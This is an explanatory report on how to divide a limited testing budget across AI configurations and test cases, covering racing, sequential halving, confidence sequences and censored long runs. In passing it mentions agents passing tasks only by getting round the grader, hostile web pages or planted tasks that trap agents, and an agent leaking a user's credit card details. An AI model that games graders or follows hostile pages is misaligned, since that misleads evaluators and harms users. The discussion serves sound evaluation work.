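# Adaptive allocation of evaluation budgets across AI test cases when a small share is adversarial

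## What is being allocated, and why can a few test cases dominate the budget?

Evaluators test an AI system by running it on a set of tasks and scoring the results. When running every trial would take too much time or money, they have to choose which ones to run. Adaptive allocation means making that choice as results come in. Evaluators decide which systems to keep testing, on which tasks, how many times, and how long to wait before giving up on a trial. The problem is most severe for AI agents, which work through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, because an agent may need a minute for one task and ten hours for another.

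A *configuration* is one candidate under comparison, either a model alone or a model with a particular prompt, set of tools or parameter setting. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026), for example, compares combinations of model, prompting technique and temperature, the parameter that sets how random a model's output is. A *test case* is one task, prompt or problem instance used to evaluate configurations, and a *run* is one attempt by one configuration at one test case. A test case may need several runs because the same configuration can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

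Much of this vocabulary comes from algorithm configuration, the field of tuning the parameters of problem-solving programs. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (Schede, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) describes the task as finding the configuration with the lowest average cost over a distribution of problem instances, where cost is often run time. In the best case it cites, tuning cut one solver's mean run time on software-verification problems from 787.1 seconds to 1.5 seconds.

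The *evaluation budget* is the total number of runs, tokens or hours, or the amount of money, available for testing. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by them.) The choice of unit matters because a run can use little of one resource and a lot of another. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes an agent that operates a desktop computer. The sandboxed desktop, not the model, accounted for more than 70% of the execution time, so halving the agent's token use would shorten its evaluation only slightly.

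A *cap* is the limit at which the evaluator stops an unfinished run, and a run that hits its cap is a *censored run*. In the notation of *LeapsAndBounds* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2018), if a run would take time R and its cap is τ, the evaluator observes only min(R, τ) and whether the run finished. For a censored run, the evaluator therefore has only a lower bound on the time needed and may not know how the run would have ended. Many benchmarks score censored runs as zero, a convention that is easy to mistake for a measurement.

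### A thousand tasks, twenty of them long

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks. For a given configuration, 980 take 1 minute each and 20 take 10 hours each. A full pass takes 980 + 20 × 600 = 12,980 minutes, or about nine days of machine time. The 20 long tasks are 2% of the benchmark but use 92% of that time. With a 10-minute cap, a pass takes 980 + 20 × 10 = 1,180 minutes and leaves those 20 tasks unresolved. The evaluator could run eleven capped passes in the time of one full pass.

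Testing on a random subset does not solve this problem, because the evaluator does not know in advance which tasks are long. A random subset of 100 of the 1,000 tasks contains two long ones on average, but about 12% of such subsets contain none. An evaluator who drew one of these would finish in 100 minutes and project 1,000 minutes for the full pass, a thirteenth of the true figure. A subset with four long tasks would take 2,496 minutes.

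Real agent benchmarks are expensive enough that it matters how the budget is allocated. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, costs several hundred dollars. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of roughly $800 for testing one agent on a selection of eight benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. They left one model out of one web-browsing benchmark because they estimated that the test would cost about $20,000.

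Spending was also lopsided in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 77 long command-line tasks with a three-hour cap on each. Between 83% and 99% of each model's estimated spending went to tasks that it never solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 on an unsolved task and $101 on a solved one. Each step of a run sends the whole history so far back to the model, so late steps cost more than early ones. The third hour took 51% of all spending and yielded 21% of the solves. These estimates use list prices and ignore providers' discounts for repeated input, so they overstate the cost of the late hours. The expensive group is also much larger than in the thousand-task example. Astra left 40 of the 77 tasks unsolved, and by these figures they took roughly 87% of its bill. In both cases, spending is lopsided because solved runs stop early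 and unsolved ones tend to go on to the cap.

Run times show the same skew. In *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific workflows, the slowest system had a median time of 54.9 minutes per task, a mean of 112.8 and a 90th percentile of 272.2. Long runs can also change which system looks faster. One configuration of GPT-5.6 Terra had a higher median time than GPT-5.6 Sol (14.0 minutes against 7.8) but a lower mean (21.8 against 22.8), because fewer of its runs were very long.

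### Hard, defective and adversarial cases

A *hard* case is valid but uses a lot of the budget or is rarely solved. A *defective* case has a fault in its construction or grading. An *adversarial* case is one that somebody chose or planted to make the system or the evaluation fail. An agent may work for ten hours because the problem is long, because it keeps retrying a dead download link, or because a hostile web page keeps it repeating the same steps. In all three situations, the log shows a censored run and a score of zero.

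Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, tried to sort such zeros. They took the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found 125 tasks that no agent had passed honestly. They then applied a sequence of checks to each:

- If the author's own reference solution failed, they labelled the task broken (14 tasks).
- If infrastructure faults accounted for at least half of the failed attempts, they labelled it infrastructure-limited (8).
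- If saved files proved that an agent could pass only by getting round the grader, they labelled it exploit-only (4).
- If the reference solution passed every time anyone had run it, they certified the task as unsolved (78).
- The remaining 21 tasks had too little evidence for any label.

Two of the tasks scored zero for different reasons. On one, 33 honest attempts failed although the reference solution worked, and the median failed attempt produced 275,373 tokens of output. On the other, infrastructure failures ended all 18 attempts before any substantive work began. Certification is also weaker evidence than the word suggests, since 53 of the 78 certificates rest on a single run of the reference solution.

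The scheme has no label for a hostile task. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues ran what they call adversarial trials, but they told the agents to cheat, which tests the grader. A task built to exhaust agents and supplied with a working solution would pass every check and be counted among the 78. Evaluators can't reliably infer intent from a run log, so those who worry about planted cases need other evidence, such as who submitted the task.

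Defects are common even after careful review. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated auditing and exploit testing before release, yet Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. One task's grader required the agent to preserve a database file byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. Nineteen of the 28 were labeled "hard". After repairs, pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%. Agents had often been solving these tasks, but the grader had been rejecting their solutions. The faults also distorted the record of how many tokens were wasted. In the conference version of the audit, also titled *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re calculate that 28.8% of the tokens used in failed runs on the changed tasks had gone to work that the repaired benchmark confirmed as solvable.

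Runs can also score zero because of limits the evaluator sets. Buchanan and colleagues report that over half of the failed runs on the repaired benchmark were timeouts, with the share ranging from 18% to 68% depending on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools. They also found that much of the apparent difference in ability between two harnesses was due to speed. When they extended the time limit up to 32-fold, a gap of about 20 points on the model GPT-5.4 mostly closed, and a gap of 30 points on a smaller version of the model shrank to 5.

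Memory limits do something similar. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares six resource settings for Terminal-Bench 2.0, with the same model and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 0.5% with no limits, and the score rose by 6 points. Up to three times the specified resources, errors fell but the score barely moved, because most of the crashed runs were going to fail anyway. Beyond that point the score rose because the extra memory let agents use approaches that the limits had ruled out. A tight memory limit can therefore change what a benchmark measures as well as how much it costs.

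Generous time limits make other causes of error easier to see. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench gave every task in version 4.0 a flat limit of eight hours, and leading models then rarely or never timed out. The remaining errors were mostly refusals to do the task, which also score zero, and runs that exceeded the output token limit.

### Three goals that compete for the budget

How much money a troublesome case deserves depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

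Someone who wants to *choose the best configuration* needs to know only how the configurations differ. A task that every configuration fails, or that every configuration solves, cannot change a ranking by pass rate. No model solved 24 of the 77 tasks that Li and colleagues used, so the runs on those tasks were expensive but did nothing to separate the models by pass rate. For the same reason, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench removed two tasks that all the latest models solved five times out of five. The budget should go to the close contenders and to the tasks that distinguish them. In the thousand-task example, suppose two configurations leave the same 20 tasks unresolved. If one leads the other by more than 20 solved tasks among the remaining 980, finishing those 20 cannot reverse the order.

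That reasoning depends on the time cap not having already determined the ranking. A shorter cap hurts slow, steady configurations most. Li and colleagues calculate that with a cap of one hour instead of three, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth and DeepSeek V4 Pro thirteenth instead of eighth. Astra, by contrast, had 34 of its 36 solves within the first hour.

*Estimating an average score* requires a representative spread of tasks, including those that every configuration solves. Dropping two of those tasks lowers the average without changing the ranking. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a partial budget can save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks. A few unresolved cases can shift the average only slightly. If a configuration solves 700 of the 980 short tasks, its true score is between 70% and 72%, whatever would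 have happened on the other 20, which were unresolved.

An evaluator may instead want to *find rare failures, or put an upper limit on how often they occur*. A *safety-relevant failure* is an outcome harmful enough to matter for a release decision even if it is rare. Averages can hide such failures. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. Random testing can easily miss rare failures too, because one that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000. For this goal, the budget should go towards the *tail*, the small share of cases or runs with the worst outcomes or the highest costs. The 20 tasks that a 10-minute cap sets aside are part of that tail and may contain the failures the evaluator is looking for.

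### How precisely a thousand runs measure an average

Any average over a limited number of runs carries *sampling error*, the gap between the observed average and the one that unlimited testing would give. A standard tool for bounding it is Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the observed average misses the true one by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this chance equal to a chosen failure probability ζ and solving for t gives

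t = √( ln(2/ζ) / (2n) ).

With n = 1,000 and ζ = 0.05, ln(2/ζ) is 3.69 and t is 0.043. A thousand runs are therefore enough to estimate the average to within 4.3 percentage points, with at most a 5% chance of a larger error. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400.

The bound is loose because it holds for any distribution of scores in that range. For pass/fail scores near 50%, the usual normal approximation gives about 3.1 points. Weisz and colleagues use a variant, the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the measured variance and is tighter when results vary little.

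The margin also depends on which average the evaluator wants to estimate. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard has 89 tasks with five runs on each. If the evaluator wants the average for those 89 tasks only, all 445 runs count as independent evidence and the margin is 6.4 points. If the evaluator wants the average for command-line work in general, with the 89 tasks as a random sample, repeat runs on one task cannot replace new tasks, and the margin is 14.4 points. Repeat runs are still useful because the score from a single run per task can vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that this score shifted by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Published improvements are often no larger than that.

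The bound is far less useful for run times, because the margin of error t scales with the range of the quantity being measured. Run times in the thousand-task example go up to 600 minutes, so 1,000 runs estimate the mean only to within about 26 minutes, which is twice the mean of 13 minutes. Capping run times at 10 minutes reduces the margin to 0.43 minutes, around a capped mean of 1.18 minutes. However, the cap changes the quantity being estimated, and a guarantee based on it has to leave out a share of the hardest cases.

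### Stopping rules and notation

In a *fixed-budget* problem, the evaluator has a set number of runs and wants the smallest possible error at the end. Xie and colleagues note that many methods for testing language models work this way, with a budget such as 10% of all configuration-example pairs. In a *fixed-confidence* problem, the evaluator sets an acceptable error probability and tries to reach it in as few runs as possible. An *anytime* method requires neither number in advance. The evaluator can stop it at any moment and have an answer with a guarantee, and the answer improves with more runs. Hoeffding's bound as given above is not anytime, because it covers only a single look at the data after a preset number of runs.

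The methods for this problem come from separate literatures, chiefly algorithm configuration, bandit theory (the study of how to divide trials among uncertain options), robust statistics and AI evaluation. Few papers treat the whole problem. Xie and colleagues, for instance, cover budgets, stopping and choice among configurations, but their experiments assume that every example costs the same for a given configuration, which excludes a tail of expensive examples.

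The literatures also clash over symbols. Four recur throughout, with these meanings:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the thousand-task example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Tolerance | How far from the best configuration the selected one may be | ε = 0.02 accepts a score two points below the best |
| δ | Discarded share | The fraction of a configuration's hardest cases that a guarantee may ignore | δ = 0.02 covers the 20 ten-hour tasks |
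| ζ | Failure probability | The chance that a stated guarantee is false | ζ = 0.05 in the calculation of the 4.3 points |
| η | Contaminated share | The fraction of results with arbitrary values in place of the real ones | η = 0.01 means ten false results |

Weisz and colleagues use the first three symbols in these senses, with ε as a ratio. Their procedure looks for a configuration that exceeds the run-time cap on at most a fraction δ of instances and has a capped mean run time at most (1 + ε) times the best configuration's mean. In other papers, δ is the failure probability, and in work on corrupted data, ε is often the contaminated share. A "δ of 0.05" may therefore mean that a guarantee excludes one case in twenty, or that it covers every case but has a 5% chance of being wrong.

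## When can a losing configuration be dropped, and can the evaluator stop at any time?

Testing eight configurations on 1,000 cases takes 8,000 runs if none is dropped. Some are usually losing badly long before the end. Racing saves their remaining runs by taking the configurations through the cases side by side and dropping each one once the evidence shows that it is worse. A configuration dropped by mistake never gets another run, so it matters a lot how much evidence the evaluator requires before dropping one.

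### The first races

Maron and Moore (1993), in *Hoeffding Races*, used racing to choose between machine-learning models. They measured each model's error by leave-one-out cross-validation, which hides one data point at a time and has the model predict it from the rest. Their models stored the data and looked up similar points, so hiding a point required no retraining, and each prediction was a single run that took little computation. As predictions accumulate, the evaluator uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute an interval around each model's average error so far. Once one model's interval lies entirely above another's, the evaluator drops the model with the higher error. This removes the worst models early and leaves the remaining computation for separating the good ones. Maron and Moore argued that the same procedure would suit any kind of model selection.

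Birattari and colleagues brought racing to algorithm configuration in 2002 with F-Race. F-Race runs all surviving configurations on the same problem instance and ranks them. It then applies the Friedman test, which checks whether the ranks collected so far differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, F-Race uses pairwise tests to find the configurations that are significantly worse than the best one and drops them. Because the tests use only ranks, a configuration that comes last on an instance is penalized the same whether it took one hour or ten.

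López-Ibáñez and colleagues' irace, described in 2016, runs such races in a loop. The survivors of one race shape the distribution from which irace draws new configurations, and the best survivors compete against those new configurations in the next race. Both methods are heuristics. They test again after each new instance at an ordinary significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so a 5% level does not mean a 5% chance of losing the best configuration over a whole race.

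### Successive elimination

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, gave racing a proof. As the lecture notes in the University of Washington's *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits, Pure Exploration* set it out, their successive elimination algorithm keeps a set of active configurations, gives each of them one new run per round, and then removes the clear losers. In a standard form of the rule for scores between 0 and 1, with n configurations at the start, the evaluator drops a configuration after m rounds if its average is more than 2α below the leader's, where

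α = √( ln(4nm²/ζ) / (2m) ).

This is Hoeffding's bound with a much smaller failure probability. The evaluator checks n averages after every round and needs all of them to be accurate every time, so the rule divides ζ among all the averages in all the rounds. Each average in round m gets ζ/(2nm²). These shares add up to (ζ/2)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is about 0.82ζ, so with probability at least 1 − ζ no average is ever off by more than α. In that case the rule never drops the best configuration. Its average is at most α too low and the leader's is at most α too high, so the best configuration is never more than 2α behind.

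The proof requires many runs. With 8 configurations, 1,000 runs each and ζ = 0.05, the logarithm is 20.3 and α is 0.101, so the evaluator can drop a configuration only when its observed score trails by at least 20 points. If the true gap is exactly 20 points, the observed gap will reach that threshold about half the time. The same 95% guarantee covers a drop by 1,000 runs each only if the true gap is at least 4α, or 40 points. For the rule to act on an observed gap of 5 points, each configuration needs about 21,000 runs.

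Some of these runs are unavoidable. Even-Dar and colleagues show that finding a configuration within ε of the best takes on the order of (n/ε²)·ln(1/ζ) runs, which matches a known lower bound up to constant factors. Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of runs needed in the worst case, for any procedure. The rest of the runs are needed because the bound is crude and the evaluator checks the results after every run. An evaluator who commits in advance to ten checks, the last at 1,000 runs, can split ζ into 80 equal shares and act on a gap of 12.7 points.

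### Low variance and shared cases

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin whether a configuration passes 50% or 95% of the time. The empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance V, can do better in the second case. In the version that Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, the margin is

√( 2VL/m ) + 7L / (3(m − 1)),

where L is the logarithm that comes from the failure probability. The first term shrinks with the variance. The second does not, and at small m it eats up the gain. For configurations that pass about 95% of the time, in the eight-way race above, the threshold at 1,000 runs falls only from 20 points to 19. At 10,000 runs it falls from 7.1 to 4.3.

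Most configurations have pass rates in the middle of the range, where variance is high and comparing them on the same cases helps more. Suppose A solves 70% of cases and B solves 65%, and on 15% of the cases only one of them succeeds. If they run on separate random samples, the difference between one run of A and one run of B has a variance of 0.21 + 0.2275, or about 0.44. If they run on the same case, the variance is 0.15 − 0.05², or about 0.15, because the difference is zero when both solve the case or both fail it. By the usual normal approximation, a single comparison with a 95% margin of 5 points takes about 230 shared cases, compared with about 670 runs per configuration on separate samples.

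Pairing alone does not help a race that uses Hoeffding's bound. The difference between two scores runs from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single score, so the bound gives the same 2α as before. To benefit from pairing, the evaluator has to use a bound that depends on variance.

### Halving the field on a fixed budget

An evaluator with a set number of runs can use sequential halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh introduced in 2013. It divides the budget equally among log₂n rounds and drops the worse half of the field after each. With 8 configurations and 2,400 runs there are three rounds of 800:

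| Round | Configurations | Runs each | Dropped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 400 | 1 |

An even split would have given every configuration 300 runs. Whether halving beats it depends on the field. Take a best configuration that passes 70% of the time, one rival at 65% and six stragglers at 45%. The even split picks the rival about 9% of the time. In the 400-run final the rival wins about 6.5% of the time, and if the evaluator also counts the finalists' earlier runs, for 700 each, that falls to about 2%. Now put all seven rivals at 60%. Halving then loses the best configuration about 3% of the time, no better than the even split, and most of the danger is at the first cut, where there are only 100 runs to go on. (These are normal approximations that treat the results as independent.)

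Karnin and colleagues proved that the chance of picking the wrong configuration is at most

3·log₂n · exp( −T / (8·H₂·log₂n) ),

where T is the total number of runs. H₂ measures difficulty: rank the configurations from best to worst, divide each loser's rank by the square of its gap to the best, and take the largest result. With seven rivals 10 points behind, H₂ is 8/0.01 = 800, and for 2,400 runs the bound comes to 7.9. A bound on a probability says nothing once it passes 1. It would take about 100,000 runs to bring it down to 5%, although the real error at 2,400 is already around 3%. The useful content is the rate: the error falls exponentially as the budget grows.

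Halving also doesn't certify that the selected configuration is the best or close to it. The bound depends on the true gaps, which the evaluator doesn't know, and the procedure outputs only the winner, whether it led by 20 points or by one lucky run. An evaluator who needs to state that the selected configuration is within ε of the best has to add a confidence interval.

### Watching the score and stopping early

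Evaluators like to watch results come in and stop when the answer looks clear, which breaks the guarantee of an ordinary 95% interval. The interval's 5% chance of missing the true average applies to a single sample size fixed in advance. Each further look is another chance to miss, and an evaluator who stops at a striking result is more likely to stop at a miss. For normally distributed scores, five evenly spaced looks raise the chance of at least one miss to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. With unlimited looks, a miss is eventually certain. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, observe that companies routinely monitor their online experiments this way, although statisticians have known about the problem since the 1960s.

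A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size t, with a probability of at least 1 − ζ that every one of them contains the true average. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of covering the true average at each t considered separately, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has that chance of covering it at all t at once. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains this difference as moving "for all t" inside the probability statement. The evaluator may therefore stop for any reason, including one that came from the data, or continue past the planned end.

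Howard and colleagues give a simple formula. Rescaled to scores between 0 and 1, the interval after t runs is the observed average plus or minus

0.85·√( (ln ln(2t) + 0.72·ln(10.4/ζ)) / t ).

At 1,000 runs and ζ = 0.05, the margin is 6.5 points, compared with 4.3 from Hoeffding's inequality at a single look. The term ln ln(2t) accounts for the unlimited looks and grows very slowly, from 2.0 at a thousand runs to 2.7 at a million. Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only to people who need a one-line formula. Their best numerical version stays within twice the width of an ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

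Confidence sequences also improve the race. Giving each of the 8 configurations a sequence with failure probability ζ/8 lowers the threshold for dropping one at 1,000 runs from 20 points to under 15, and the evaluator can check the results any number of times. The next table lists the thresholds for the eight-way race.

| Rule for dropping a configuration (ζ = 0.05) | Gap needed at 1,000 runs each | Gap needed at 10,000 runs each |
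|---|---|---|
| Successive elimination with Hoeffding's bound | 20.1 points | 7.1 points |
| Hoeffding's bound at ten looks set in advance | 12.7 points | 4.0 points |
| Confidence sequence, one-line formula | 14.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Empirical Bernstein bound on shared cases, with 15% disagreement | 18.5 points | 4.1 points |

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses a different construction to get intervals that adapt to the data without a crude second term. It sets up an imaginary game for every candidate value c of the true average. In each game, a statistician starts with one unit of money and bets on each result before seeing it. A result X multiplies the money by 1 + λ(X − c), where λ is the stake. If the true average is c, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/ζ is at most ζ. Reaching 1/ζ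 is therefore good grounds for ruling c out. The interval at any moment consists of the candidates not yet ruled out.

With ζ = 0.05, the target is 20 units. For the candidate c = 0.5, a stake of 0.8 multiplies the money by 1.4 after a pass and by 0.6 after a failure. If the configuration passes 70% of the time, the logarithm of the money grows by about 0.08 per run, and the statistician rules out 50% after roughly 36 runs. That stake is the best one for a 70% pass rate, but a real evaluator doesn't know the pass rate, so the strategies that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas propose adjust the stake based on the results so far. In their simulations, the resulting intervals were much narrower than Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein intervals. Both older intervals are special cases of betting with particular stakes, according to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023).

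Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also cover evaluations that work through a fixed list of cases in random order without repeats, as most benchmarks do. The interval then tightens faster because each finished case leaves less of the list unknown.

### What adaptive selection has achieved on language models

Most work on language models gives up the strict guarantees and uses far fewer runs. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2025), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, adapted an algorithm called UCB-E. It adds a bonus of √(a/k) to each configuration's average score, where k is the number of runs that configuration has had. The configuration with the highest total gets the next run, on a random case it has not yet tried. With a = 1, a configuration that averages 60% after 100 runs has a total of 0.70. A leader that averages 68% after 400 runs has a total of 0.73, so it gets the next run. If its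 average stays at 68%, the other configuration gets no more runs until the leader's total falls to 0.70, after about 2,500 runs.

Their second algorithm, UCB-E-LRF, uses correlations between results. It arranges all scores in a table with a row for each configuration and a column for each case. It assumes that a simple pattern explains most of the table, roughly that each configuration has one strength and each case has one level of difficulty. After scoring a random 5% of the table, it fits this pattern 64 times on slightly different subsets of the results and uses the fits to estimate the missing scores. It then picks the configuration whose estimated average plus a bonus for uncertainty is highest, and runs it on the untried case where the 64 estimates of its score vary most.

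Zhou and colleagues tested both algorithms on six tables of recorded scores, with 103 to 205 configurations and 784 to 1,546 cases, and repeated each experiment 50 times. In the most favourable comparison they highlight, 153 models on the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval, their algorithms found the best model in every trial after using 8% of the table's scores, while methods that picked runs at random needed 80–90%. Their main claim is that 5–15% of the usual resources are enough. The share depends on how close the contenders are, and ranged from just under 5% on the easiest table to over 20% on the hardest, which compared 205 prompts for one small model. Plain UCB-E did slightly better on easy tables, and the pattern-fitting version saved about 10% of the table on hard ones.

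These savings are an empirical finding, and the theorem behind UCB-E does not explain them. The theorem limits the error probability to 2Tn·exp(−(T − n)/(18H₁)), where H₁ is the sum of 1/gap² over all losing configurations. For the easiest of the six tables, H₁ is 966, and even if T is the whole table of 123,970 runs, the bound is about 31,000, so it is uninformative. Zhou and colleagues also set a = 1 because it worked best on these same tables. None of this makes the results wrong, but an evaluator with a new kind of task, especially one with a few enormous cases, cannot count on the 5–15%.

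GittinsEval, by Xie and colleagues, does not use a preset budget. It starts with a prior belief about each configuration's average score and updates it after every batch. It then computes an index for each configuration, which is how good the best alternative would have to be for further testing of that configuration to no longer be worth its cost. The index is higher when a configuration looks strong, has a score that is still uncertain, or costs little to run. The method gives the next batch to the configuration with the highest index, and stops testing when that configuration has already finished the benchmark.

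GittinsEval also keeps a running recommendation, the configuration with the highest estimated score after subtracting one standard deviation of uncertainty. The evaluator can use this recommendation at any time but, unlike with a confidence sequence, gets no range for the configuration's score that holds without further assumptions. Xie and colleagues' guarantees assume normally distributed batch averages, and they state that their optimality result is not a distribution-free guarantee of finding the best configuration. To get a valid range as well, an evaluator can let GittinsEval choose the runs and compute a confidence sequence for each configuration from the results, so long as each configuration takes its cases in random order.

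In tests on recorded scores, GittinsEval often came close to the best configuration at 1–2% of the cost of exhaustive evaluation, and its stopping rule typically ended the test at 1–10% of that cost. The largest tests used the 57 subjects of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, with 1,500 configurations in each. Two choices make these results optimistic. Xie and colleagues set the parameter that trades score against cost after studying its effect on these benchmarks, and the stronger of their two versions takes its prior from the average scores in the same tables it then searches. They note that in practice a user would have to get that prior from related tasks or a separate sample.

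In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) study how to rank the top models reliably, rather than only find the best one, when each score takes a human annotator's time. One of their rules picks the next model to evaluate with probability proportional to 1/rank, so the current leader gets twice as many evaluations as the runner-up. They prove that this is optimal for an objective that weights models by 1/rank², provided all models' scores are equally noisy. In practice the noise differs, and the rule keeps evaluating the leader even when its place is already secure. Their second rule therefore picks the model whose evaluation would most increase confidence in the ranking. In simulations on machine-translation benchmarks, adaptive allocation ranked the top models better than an even split of the same budget.

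*Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Hong and colleagues, 2026) handles configurations that use different amounts of the budget per run and have several goals, such as accuracy and speed. Its elimination procedure looks for every configuration that no other beats on all goals, and its error probability falls exponentially with the budget. The procedure needs to know in advance how much of the budget a run will use, and it assumes that this amount depends only on the configuration. Like GittinsEval, it therefore cannot account for a case that takes 600 times as long as its neighbours.

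### The winner's score is too high

If the winning configuration scored 67%, that score is probably too high, because a configuration wins partly by being good and partly by being lucky. If all eight configurations have a true pass rate of 60% and each gets 100 runs, the standard error of each average is 4.9 points, and the highest of the eight averages is expected to be 1.42 standard errors above the true rate. The expected winning score is therefore 67%, with the extra seven points due entirely to luck. This bias grows with the number of configurations and shrinks as each gets more runs. It is also smaller when configurations share a base model, because they tend to be lucky on the same cases.

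Intervals that hold for all configurations at once, like the eight confidence sequences above, still cover the winner's true score because they cover every configuration's. The winner's observed average is still too high, however. The simple remedy is to hold some cases out of the selection and score the winner on them.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a version that uses fewer resources. It starts after the prompt search has produced a fixed shortlist, and it uses cases that the search did not use. SIREN randomly splits these cases in half ten times. In each split, the scores on one half set each shortlisted configuration's weight, and the result is the weighted average of the configurations' scores on the other half. SIREN then averages the ten results and computes an interval that includes the uncertainty from selection.

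The experiments covered eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with two prompt-search methods and four search budgets. Compared with a common reference value, the winner's own score was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on subject and search method, while SIREN's estimate was off by between −0.20 and +0.08. The error affected decisions about whether the tuned prompt beat the default one. The winner's score agreed with the reference in 109 of 176 comparisons, and SIREN's estimate agreed in 167.

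That comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting rule. With the setting in the main experiments, a configuration that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the result is close to the average of the shortlist. Part of the 3.1 points is therefore a real difference between the best candidate and a typical one. Another method in the same experiments measures the luck more fairly by picking a single winner on one half of the cases and scoring it on the other, over ten splits. Its estimates were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's own score in all four settings, and some of that gap may arise because using only half the cases leads to a slightly worse winner. Zhang and colleagues use soft weights because a tiny change in the data flips a hard choice when candidates are nearly tied. In their simulations of such near-ties, the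 95% intervals for hard selection covered the truth only 89.8% of the time. An evaluator who will deploy one configuration still needs that configuration's score, which SIREN does not estimate with these settings.

### When the hard cases come first

All these rules assume that the cases so far resemble the cases to come. This assumption fails when a benchmark is sorted by topic, source or difficulty, as benchmarks often are. For example, a benchmark of 1,000 cases might begin with 100 hard ones of a similar kind. Configuration A solves 80% of the ordinary cases and 5% of the hard ones, while B solves 70% and 65%. A is better over the whole benchmark, with 72.5% against 69.5%, but it trails B by 60 points after the first 100 cases. With eight configurations, the threshold for successive elimination is 56 points at that stage, so the evaluator drops A, even though the rule provably almost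 never drops the best configuration when its assumption holds. Sequential halving also makes its first cut after these 100 cases.

A confidence sequence would not have prevented it. When the expected score changes from case to case, Howard and colleagues' intervals stay valid but cover the average of the expected scores so far. For A, that average is 5%, and the interval around it is correct.

Some evaluators put difficult or informative cases first to learn more from each run. Zouhar and colleagues point out that this handicaps any model that has been tested on only the beginning of the list. They correct for it with an additive model, in which a score is the sum of the tested model's quality, the case's difficulty and noise. They use the fitted values to fill in the missing results, then average every model's scores over the same full list. This works if hard cases lower every model's score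 by about the same amount, but in the example they don't. B scores only 5 points lower on the hard cases than on the ordinary ones, so the correction would predict that A solves 10% of the ordinary cases, when it actually solves 80%.

Shuffling the list works better. In a random order, the first 100 cases contain about ten of the hard ones. The mix favours B only if it contains 15 or more, which happens in about 6% of shuffles, and B's expected lead is then usually no more than a few points, far below the elimination threshold of 56 points. Random order turns the cluster of hard cases into ordinary sampling error, which the bounds already allow for. Giving every configuration the same shuffled list also ensures that none of them draws more hard cases than the others.

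Shuffling does not help with cases that are too rare to appear before the race ends. In the thousand-task example, about one in eight random subsets of 100 tasks contains none of the 20 ten-hour tasks, and a race that ends after such a subset has compared the configurations only on short tasks. Shuffling also spreads defective or planted cases evenly through the list without removing any, and a false score does the same damage at any position.

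Running cases in parallel can undo the shuffle. If the evaluator starts all 1,000 tasks at once, 980 might finish within a minute and the other 20 ten hours later. Until then, the available results come only from the faster tasks, even if the starting order was random. A configuration that finishes its easy cases quickly and gets stuck on the rest will look strong at every early check. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator has to wait until every run in a batch has finished or reached its cap before judging that batch.

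## Why must a share of the hardest cases be ignored to get any guarantee?

Waiting for every run in a batch to finish may take forever, and stopping runs at a cap changes what the evaluator measures. Researchers in algorithm configuration have still proved guarantees about running time, but all of these guarantees exclude the small share of cases that are hardest for each configuration. Without that exclusion, no procedure can be guaranteed to produce a result within any fixed amount of time.

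### Why no sample settles the mean

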